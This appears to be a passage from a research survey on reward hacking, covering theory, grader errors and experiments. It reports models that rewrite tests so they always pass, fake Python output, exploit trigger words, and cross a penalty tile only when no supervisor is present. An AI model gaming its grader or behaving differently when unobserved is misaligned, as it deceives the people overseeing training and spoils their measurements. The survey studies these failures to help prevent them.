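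The theorem shows that hacking is possible, not that training will produce it. It needs only two policies that the rewards rank differently. Training may never visit either of them, and the difference may be tiny. The best policy under the proxy can also be the best under the true reward, even when the pair of rewards is hackable. Suppose the true reward for cleaning each of three rooms is 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each. The pair is hackable because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen under the proxy, but lower under the true reward. Yet cleaning all three rooms gets the highest score under both. Predicting where successful optimization ends requires knowing the true reward of the proxy's best policy, which hackability does not determine.

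A flawed simulator can cause the same disagreement even when the reward function is correct. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to their actions, and train on its predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a pair of world models as exploitable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. It proves that, on any set of policies with some volume, every pair of world models is exploitable unless they are equivalent or one is trivial.

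The earlier proof does not apply to world models, because return is not linear in a world model's probabilities. The new proof compares the gradients of return under two models. If some small change to a policy raises its return under one model and lowers it under the other, the models rank the original and changed policies differently. If no such change exists for any policy, the models rank all policies identically. The same argument applies to reward functions, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case. The exception for finite sets of policies needed a small correction, and no similar guarantee holds for world models.

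The more practical result in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concerns disagreements larger than some tolerance ε. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any one action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No disagreement can exceed ε in both models as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with an error of 1% is safe up to a horizon of 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. A horizon of 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%. Longer horizons allow more exploitation, as with the loop and the finish line.

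### Stopping before the true reward falls

Visit counts also explain why true reward often rises at first and falls later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains this pattern geometrically and derives a rule for when to stop optimizing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among proposals to limit optimization power.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and the points that policies can reach form a region with flat faces. Return is linear in these coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the proxy and true directions are less than 90° apart, both rewards rise as long as training can move straight in the proxy direction. When training reaches a face of the region, it has to turn and move along the face. The new direction still raises the proxy reward, but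 the true reward falls if this direction is more than 90° from the true one.

If the new direction is at an angle φ to the proxy direction, it is at most φ + θ from the true direction. The true reward is therefore certain to rise while φ + θ is less than 90°, and the rule is to stop training when φ + θ reaches 90°. At that point, proxy reward rises per unit of distance at sin θ times the rate it would if training moved straight in the proxy direction. This is half the unobstructed rate for θ = 30° and about 17% of it for θ = 10°.

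The developer needs an upper bound on θ, which may be hard to get without measuring the true reward. Because the rule guards against the worst true reward within that angle, it may also stop a run that would have continued to improve. The rule does not change the endpoint of training, so a run resumed under the same proxy will continue along the same face toward it.

### Capability thresholds

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study, tested how an agent's capability affects reward hacking. It used nine flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, COVID response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Its main measure of capability was the size of the neural network, which it varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In single environments, it also varied training length, action precision and observation quality.

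For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of these cases the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down. The average commute also rose, because the car on the ramp never finished its trip.

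The hackability theorem also applies to the other four proxies unless they are equivalent to the true reward, but disagreement between the rewards was not enough to make larger networks do worse. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived longer and scored more points in the actual game, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane frozen at the start of the level. In another Riverraid task, increasing network size did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

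These thresholds come from comparing separate runs with networks of different sizes, so a sudden drop between two sizes does not imply a sudden onset within a single run. Whether some cases count as misalignment also depends on how one defines the task. In the glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment because their true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money.

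Newer results with language models suggest that greater capability can also make an exploit more selective. In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, also by Leike and colleagues, the shortest path to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The proxy reward deducts 30 points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes, while the true reward deducts them every time. Çağatan and Zhao found that two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model reached a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model reached a proxy reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25.

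If an episode is worth about 40 points before penalties, a model that always crosses the tile would average 25 in proxy reward and 10 in true reward. A model that crosses it only when unsupervised would average 40 in proxy reward and 25 in true reward. These averages suggest that the smaller model ignored the supervisor, while the larger one learned when the penalty applied. The larger model's exploit earned more proxy reward and, unlike in the traffic task, more true reward too.

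### Checking each experience before learning from it

More recently, Opryshko and colleagues found that two standard algorithms hacked the reward when an exploit earned more reward than the intended task. They trained DDQN, a value-based algorithm for discrete actions, in four gridworlds, and TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a policy alongside its critic, on three simulated robots. In the gridworld Rocks and Diamonds, for example, a switch changes the observed reward for delivering a rock from −1 to +10, while the true reward still favours diamonds. In the Reacher task, a robot arm gets 50 extra points if it stays in a small region for 15 consecutive steps instead of reaching for its target. TD3 consistently discovered this exploit whenever the target happened to lie inside that region during training.

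The exploit does not always lead to a stable, high-scoring policy. A simulated four-legged robot received a bonus for striking the ground hard while running fast, which simulated a speed sensor corrupted by the impacts. TD3 ended with worse true performance when trained with this bonus than without it. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing the bonus made the learned gait unstable.

Modification-Considering Value Learning is designed to keep such experiences out of the training data. When the agent observes a new transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state), it trains two copies of its networks for the same number of updates, one with the transition and one without it. It then runs both policies in a model of the environment and scores them with its current reward model and critic, which stay frozen during the comparison. If the policy trained with the transition scores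 at least as well as the other, the agent keeps the transition. Otherwise it discards the transition and resets the episode.

The method needs a long forecast to prevent hacking. Each copy trains for 500 to 7,500 updates in the gridworlds, and for 10,000 on the robot tasks, before the comparison. A version that compared policies after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because the critic already assigned the exploit a higher value by the time the policy changed. Forecasts that were too short only delayed hacking, while sufficiently long ones can prevent it for the whole run.

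The agent also needs initial data without hacking, because it judges new behaviour by what it has already learned to value. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data in a version of each environment without the exploit. For the robots, random movements were enough, since they almost never triggered the bonus. In one gridworld, 300 steps of pretraining on such data prevented hacking in every run. Without pretraining, the method did no better than DDQN.

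Across all seven tasks, with ten seeds each, the method performed about as well as an agent trained directly on the true reward. On the robot tasks, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as TD3. The check was often unnecessary, since an agent that learned from every transition with a frozen pretrained reward model matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, however, nine of ten runs without the check did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In a fourth gridworld, where a bucket makes dry tomato plants look watered, the method worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked which plants were actually wet.

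These results show that filtering experiences can keep a policy on the intended task when the exploit earns more reward, at least for the length of the experiments (up to a million steps on the robots). But the filter depends on a reward model that does not already give the exploit high reward. Opryshko and colleagues point out that it would not stop the boat in CoastRunners from circling in the lagoon. The targets give the same points there as they do during a proper race, so a reward model trained on proper races would also learn to reward hitting them.

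## Which grading errors can be exploited

A grader for mathematics or code usually just accepts or rejects a response. Accepting a wrong response is a false positive, and rejecting a correct one is a false negative. Only false positives can lead to an exploit. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that it accepts, or 1 − FNR.

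Errors also differ in whether a policy can learn to cause them. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on other features of the prompt or response, such as the response's format or a keyword. A policy cannot make a grader with random errors more likely to accept a wrong response, so the FPR stays constant during training. If the errors are systematic, the FPR can rise as the policy learns to write what the grader wrongly accepts.

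### The errors of real graders

Gupta and Joshi find that whether a grader tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Checkers that compare mathematical answers with a reference rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject roughly 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation. Unit tests tend to accept wrong solutions, since a few tests cannot cover every input. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests. Of the tests that language models wrote to repair such gaps, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

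Language models used as judges usually lean toward accepting answers. One judge accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges respond to superficial features unrelated to the problem, so a policy could use the same trick on every prompt. Larger judges are not reliably safer. Judges that score against a written rubric also inherit any mistakes in it.

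### Random errors and Youden's J

Suppose that a policy answers a prompt wrongly with probability p, and that the grader's errors are random. A correct response earns a reward of 1 with probability TPR, and a wrong one with probability FPR. On average, a correct response therefore earns more by

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − FNR − FPR

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often.

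The average reward is q = TPR − Jp. Subtracting it from each reward gives a correct response an expected advantage of Jp and a wrong response one of −J(1 − p), so the gap between them is still J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), which makes the gap J/σ.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into an equation for p. The softmax parameter for wrong responses falls at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) times the gap, and p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of the parameter. With learning rate η, large groups and small steps, this gives

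dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, p falls toward 0 and the policy learns the task. If J is zero, the policy has no systematic drift. If J is negative, p rises toward 1, an attracting endpoint where the policy is always wrong. According to Rad and colleagues, random errors affect how fast p approaches 0, but not whether it does, as long as J stays positive.

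They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Each row below averages five runs of 1,410 training steps without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems.

| FPR | FNR | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
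| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning reverses near J = 0, as predicted. The equation suggests that the two rows with J = 0.3 differ because frequent false positives make the rewards more variable when most responses are wrong, so GRPO divides by a larger σ. At the starting accuracy, the equation predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives, although the difference is smaller in groups of eight, many of which would give no learning signal.

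### When random errors do more than slow training

The runs with noisy graders were still behind when they stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open where they would have ended. Their equation implies that the delay can be long. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, training is about 1.7 times slower than with a perfect grader when 80% of responses are wrong, but reducing the share of wrong responses from 1% to 0.1% takes about nine times as long as with a perfect grader. At that stage, a perfect grader gives almost identical rewards, so σ is tiny and dividing by it strengthens the update. With the noisy grader, false negatives keep σ near 0.3. A run with a fixed budget may therefore stop well short of the endpoint it would share with a run that used a perfect grader.

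When the equation includes a KL penalty, the policy settles at a different endpoint, where the push from the reward balances the pull toward the reference policy. Noise lowers J, which weakens the push and leaves the policy permanently closer to where it started. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in El Mansouri and colleagues' runs, which used a KL penalty, a fixed number of epochs and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

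Some models also tolerate much less noise than J predicts. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped all the rewards for a share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

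*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar difference with a non-random error. It replaced the reference answers to some training questions with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models generalized well even when almost all the answers were corrupted, while Llama models earned high training rewards but generalized less well.

Two graders with the same J can produce different learning signals. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), one kind of noise has some chance of inverting all the verdicts in a group together. If that chance is 10%, the group's advantages are correct 90% of the time and reversed 10% of the time. Another kind has independent chances of rejecting all the group's correct responses and of accepting all its wrong ones. If each chance is 10%, the advantages are correct 81% of the time, reversed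 1% of the time and zero otherwise. Both graders have a J of 0.8 and the same average update, but the second's updates have half the variance.

In coding experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, Plesner and colleagues found that inverting the grades of whole groups of rollouts up to 20% of the time lowered validation reward by less than 1 point late in training, though the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost 3 points. Flipping the grades of individual rollouts only 10% of the time lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. They redrew the noise every time a prompt came up, so their results do not cover errors that recur whenever the policy gives the same response.

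### Planting errors in an arithmetic grader

Egashira and colleagues studied such recurring errors by adding them to the exact grader for their decimal sums. A typical problem is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each of 500 steps, the model tried 64 problems four times each. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new problems, measured by the exact grader.

| Error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
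|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects a common answer format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negative did little harm because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. They even adapted to a grader that rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Training took longer, but the grader never rewarded wrong answers.

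The two keywords had very different effects, although the grader treated them identically. With "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then mostly solved the sum correctly. Accuracy levelled off because the grader soon accepted nearly everything. With "python", the models learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. Qwen's accuracy in the "python" run fell from about 21% at the start to 0.6%, whereas with a perfect grader it ended at 85.6%.

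To predict such differences, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They take the rollouts that contain the trigger, compute the advantage the exact grader would have given each one, and average these values. The result is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses before training. Four of these runs show the pattern:

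| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct solutions and led to a plateau. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the common phrase became dominant and the rarer one declined. Similarly, in the three-outcome model, an exploit that starts out much less common than correct responses nearly disappears.

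Gupta and Joshi summarize this result by saying that the damage follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. In these four runs, the products are +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, so the best and worst results both come from negative products. It is therefore better to consider the two factors separately. The sign of the conditional advantage indicates whether the learned behaviour helps or hurts the task, and the initial frequency matters most when that sign is negative.

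The outcome also depends on how reliably the trigger fools the grader. When "python" earned a false positive only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run began to collapse and then recovered after about step 100, so the bad behaviour was not absorbing under this grader. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect grader.

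J explains this change better than conditional advantage, which cannot account for it because its definition does not involve how often the trigger works. Among responses that contain the trigger, correct ones always earn 1, while wrong ones earn 1, 0.8 or 0.5 on average, depending on the trigger's reliability. J within this set is therefore 0, 0.2 or 0.5. A policy that always uses the trigger still gets pushed toward correct answers unless the trigger is fully reliable.

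A policy must also be able to produce the trigger. One planted error made the grader accept any response whose length fell within a certain range. Most such ranges were hard to hit consistently, so the false positive rate stayed below 30% and the error only delayed training. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word "python" during training, so the grader that ruined the other two models did not harm it.

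### Errors that recur but do not spread

Real test suites contain false positives that recur every time but don't give the model a trick that works across tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. False positives in the original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points less accurate on held-out tasks than the model trained on the larger set.

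Almost half of the accepted programs that failed the larger test set turned out to be wrong on inspection, so many of the false positives were real errors. But their share did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is of little use on another, so the policy had no general behaviour to learn. Zhang interprets this as training selecting errors the model already made. This bears on a wider dispute, described by Li, Pandey and Chen, over whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking or the policy merely inherits it from the base model. The result covers small models and short runs, and does not rule out growth at larger scales.

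### A perfect check of the wrong property

A deterministic grader that always applies its rule correctly can still be exploitable. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. The model receives descriptions of several trains, some labelled eastbound and others westbound, and has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The grader checks only whether the proposed rule gives every train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

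A stricter grader renames the trains and cars before applying the rule. A real rule still works, because renaming a car doesn't change its colour, but a list of names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with each grader, and scored both copies with both graders. In the run with the simple grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The simple grader's score then kept rising while the stricter grader's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. In the run with the stricter grader, the gap stayed near zero.

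During the first half of the run, an audit of the simple grader on the model's own responses would have found almost no errors, because the policy had not yet begun to use the list of names, although that exploit was always available. The experiment had only one run per grader, so it does not show how much the onset varies, and 500 steps are too few to tell whether the plateau was permanent.

### Seven degraded graders and an exact one

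*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares several kinds of grading error and measures the true reward of every rollout exactly. The models in the study explain decisions made by access-control rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites all of those features and no others.

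The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact grader and with seven degraded versions. The model's true reward on held-out cases started at 0.731 and rose to an average of 0.871 with the exact grader. The degraded graders led to four types of outcome:

- **Padding.** One grader checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing extra features cost nothing, so the model cited more and more of them. In one run the grader's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. A grader that rewarded citing the relevant features, but did not penalize irrelevant ones, had a similar effect.
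- **Starvation.** Another grader checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every response did, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, and the true reward ended at 0.714.
- **Dilution.** A third grader randomly misread which features an explanation cited. With a 5% chance of error per feature, the true reward still reached 0.821, but with 15% it fell to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another.
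- **Little or no harm.** Three graders mostly ranked explanations correctly, even if their scores were off. One used an outdated rule set, one could not distinguish some related features, and one was a language model. Their runs ended between 0.806 and 0.875.

Random errors did about as much damage here as padding. However, with a 15% error rate for each of ten features, the grader made at least one error on about 80% of rollouts, so this result may not contradict the idea that random errors are relatively benign. The grader also scored the responses below their true quality, so its scores did not make them look better than they were.

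Arunkumar and colleagues found that two properties of a grader help predict the outcome. The first is selection error, the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It was 0.504 for the grader that checked only the decision and 0.208 for the one that checked sufficiency. The second is whether the grader tends to score responses too high or too low. After adjusting for steps without a learning signal, graders that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as graders that scored too low. This is probably because they reward a bad behaviour the policy can reach, whereas graders that score too low mostly fail to reward good behaviour.

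The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency grader reduced the true reward by 0.218 in the original runs. It also reduced it in all ten runs with a second implementation, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, and several planned tests failed to explain the difference. Both properties are therefore better for flagging a dangerous grader than for estimating how much harm it will do.

### Two graders with the same error rate

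In the three-outcome model, two graders can have the same error rate but make different errors. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem in 4% of its attempts. Another 12% are wrong and contain a certain trigger, and the remaining 84% are ordinary failures. Both graders accept every correct response. The first also accepts each wrong response at random with a probability of 12.5%. The second also accepts every wrong response that contains the trigger, but no other wrong responses. Its FPR is also 12.5%, because 12 of every 96 wrong responses contain the trigger. An audit before training would give both graders the same accuracy (88%) and the same J (0.875).

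Under softmax gradient flow, training ends very differently with the two graders. The table compares them when each is accepting 99% of responses:

| | Random errors | Exploitable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 98.9% | 2.2% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 99.0% |
| J | 0.875 | 0.01 |
| Grader accuracy | 99.9% | 3.2% |

With random errors, every kind of wrong response earns 0.125 on average, so correct responses always have a higher expected reward. With exploitable errors, responses with the trigger earn as much as correct ones and are three times as common at the start. At first, both replace ordinary failures, and the share of correct responses doubles to about 8% before falling as responses with the trigger become dominant.

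The exploitable grader never rejects a correct response, so J remains positive throughout this decline. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts steady learning whenever J is positive, but it assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to be accepted. Here J is positive only because ordinary failures receive no reward. The exploit receives the same reward as a correct response from the start.

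The same trigger can be almost harmless to a stronger policy. If correct responses start at 20% and exploits at 10%, then 10 of every 80 wrong responses are exploits, and the FPR is again 12.5%. By the time the grader accepts 99% of responses, about 92% are correct and 7% are exploits. A static error rate does not distinguish these cases because it averages over the policy's wrong responses at the time of the audit, and training changes which wrong responses the policy gives.

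Even a large improvement in measured accuracy may therefore do little for training. Gupta and Joshi describe an answer checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but raised the trained model's performance by only 0.8 points. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and probing model-based graders with adversarial responses. The probing matters because an exploit may at first be too rare to show up in samples of ordinary responses.

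## Whether and when training finds the exploit

An audit can miss an exploit that training later finds, because a training run samples far more responses than an audit does. If the policy produces an exploit with probability p, and its rollouts are independent, the chance that at least one of n rollouts is the exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the exploit has a 0.16% probability per rollout, a training step of 128 rollouts has about a 19% chance of sampling it at least once, and ten such steps have an 87% chance. As a rule of thumb, a run needs 3/p rollouts for a 95% chance, where p is the exploit's probability per rollout. For a probability of one in 100,000, that is about 300,000 rollouts. An experiment with 12,800 rollouts would probably never sample such an exploit, while one with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million would sample it about 53 times.

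The formula treats p as fixed, but training changes it from the first step. Sampling the exploit once is also rarely enough to start reward hacking. The grader has to accept the exploit, some other rollout in the group has to score lower, and the update has to make the exploit likely enough to come up again before other updates make it rarer. Hacking can therefore begin hundreds of steps after the policy first samples the exploit.

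### Rare keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests how rare an exploit can be at the start and still take over. The company trained a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, to write short texts for a reward with two parts:

reward = (1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

The visible part measures how well the text meets the requirements in the prompt. The hidden part is 1 if the text contains a certain word that the prompt never mentions, and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets how much the word counts. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and could cost as little as $0.64.

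In the first experiment, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest and set no further requirements. Each hidden word had its own run:

| Hidden word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of texts contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

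Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows an exploit down, but that no frequency above zero is low enough to be safe. "Tuesday" supports this as far as the run goes, since its use was still rising at step 100. The word should have come up about once every five steps at the start, so the model almost certainly sampled it early. Using it may also have required larger changes to the text. Stories with "Tuesday" also differed in their other words, with "iron", for example, 20 percentage points more common. By contrast, "copper" fits easily into a story set in a forest, and rewarding it barely affected other words.

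The exact relationship between frequency and delay is less certain. Above 1%, each doubling of the initial frequency shortens the delay by roughly three to five steps. Below 1%, the delay appears to grow faster, although Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening. In its figures, "copper" started out twice as common as "Tuesday" and reached 50% at least 55 steps sooner. All the frequencies are whole multiples of 1/640, so the frequency for "Tuesday" may come from a single occurrence in 640 samples. In that case, its true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

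The evidence is also narrower than the general claim. The rarest word started at 0.16%, and a word a thousand times rarer would have had only about a 2% chance of appearing in 100 steps. A keyword is an unusually easy exploit because it is a single word that fits into almost any text, whereas rewriting a test function takes many tokens that have to work together.

The keyword always adds a bonus to whatever reward the text earns for the task, so discovering it late does not change which policy is best. In the LeetCode environment, the exploit and a correct solution earn the same reward. A delay there could change the final policy, because it gives correct solutions time to become more common than the exploit.

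### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Prime Intellect then kept the hidden word fixed ("silver") and varied how the visible part scored the text. The prompts now included requirements that a program could check, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas.

| How the visible part is scored | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of texts contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
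| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking began soonest when the visible reward could not improve, either because the task was too hard or because the model had already mastered it. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the visible reward and the hidden word for the little information each update carries. If the visible reward is the same for every rollout, all of that information comes from the hidden word.

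GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make this effect stronger. Suppose one of eight rollouts contains the word. If all eight have the same visible score, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, however small w is. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 and w is 0.1, its advantage averages only about 0.6.

One run added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", which rules out the exploit word "silver". The model started using "silver" even more readily. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule made the visible reward harder to raise, while the bonus for "silver" remained. Forbidding a known exploit in the task's requirements can therefore backfire if the grader still rewards it.

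Telling the model to avoid the topic had a similar effect. Hacking took off at step 41 when the model was told not to write about metals or metallic colours, at step 51 when it was permitted to optimize for any scoring pattern, and at step 64 without any instruction. In a model with three billion parameters, hacking again started earliest under the prohibition (step 53, against 66 without an instruction), but the run with permission did not hack within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely, whatever the instruction says about them. It reports only one onset per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

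The company also found that the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaks within two steps of the onset of hacking. This follows because a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50%, the same point that defines onset. The peak therefore confirms that hacking has begun but gives little warning of it.

### Exploits that a run samples but does not adopt

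Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report runs in which exploits were so rare at the start that hacking did not become common within 300 training steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a language model as the judge. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of 14 degenerate patterns that such judges sometimes accept, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". In one run against a judge with known weaknesses, the policy produced such a response 5 times in 76,800 rollouts, and hacking never became common. Nor did it in three more runs against the most vulnerable judge.

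To get hacking at all, the researchers planted the patterns. They fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers and replaced a share of these with each pattern (0.3%, 1.2% or 4%). They then predicted which pattern training would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N · p · FPR

Here N is the number of rollouts per step (256), p is how often the policy produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. A pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3 rewarded responses per step.

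Twelve of the main runs led to hacking, which Lyu and colleagues define as a rise of at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. In all twelve, the first pattern to take off had the highest exposure. It had the highest FPR in six runs and the highest p in only two. The time until hacking was roughly proportional to 1/exposure. This is a much stronger effect than Prime Intellect found for frequencies above 1%, though the two set-ups differ in many ways. For example, the keyword experiments used a learning rate 100 times as high.

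The winning patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before their frequency rose sharply. Without planting, the policy would start with an exposure below 0.03 rewarded responses per step. At that rate, collecting 234 would take at least 7,800 steps unless the pattern became more common. A developer who tests a grader for 300 steps could conclude that it is safe, even though the policy might still find the exploit in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

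Exposure also explains why the more accurate of two related judges was easier to exploit. It judged 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the other judge, but it accepted the opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. On hard problems, all three runs against the more accurate judge led to hacking, while one of three did against the less accurate judge.

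A later exploit can replace the first one that training finds. Four runs each included two planted patterns, one more common and the other accepted more often by the judge. The more common pattern had the higher exposure and always took off first, but by step 300 the other had replaced it in three of the four runs. Once nearly every rollout in a group is an exploit, how often the judge accepts each pattern matters more than how common it was at the start.

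None of the runs on easy problems led to hacking, which seems to contradict Prime Intellect's finding that easy tasks encourage it. The results probably differ because the exploits were rewarded differently. In the keyword experiments, adding the word could raise the reward of a text that already met every requirement. With a judge that only accepts or rejects, an exploit gets no more reward than a correct answer. On easy problems, most answers in the group already get that reward, so an accepted exploit has a small advantage. On hard problems, its advantage was about 2.6 times as large.

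### Exploits planted by earlier training

Developers can also introduce exploits by accident. Before reinforcement learning, they often fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies what happens if a few of these solutions contain cheating. The task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can write a valid expression, change the target to one it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and a separate check of the original problem gives the true reward.

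Only two of the eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to hack (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B). The other six got better at the game, even though the loophole was open throughout.

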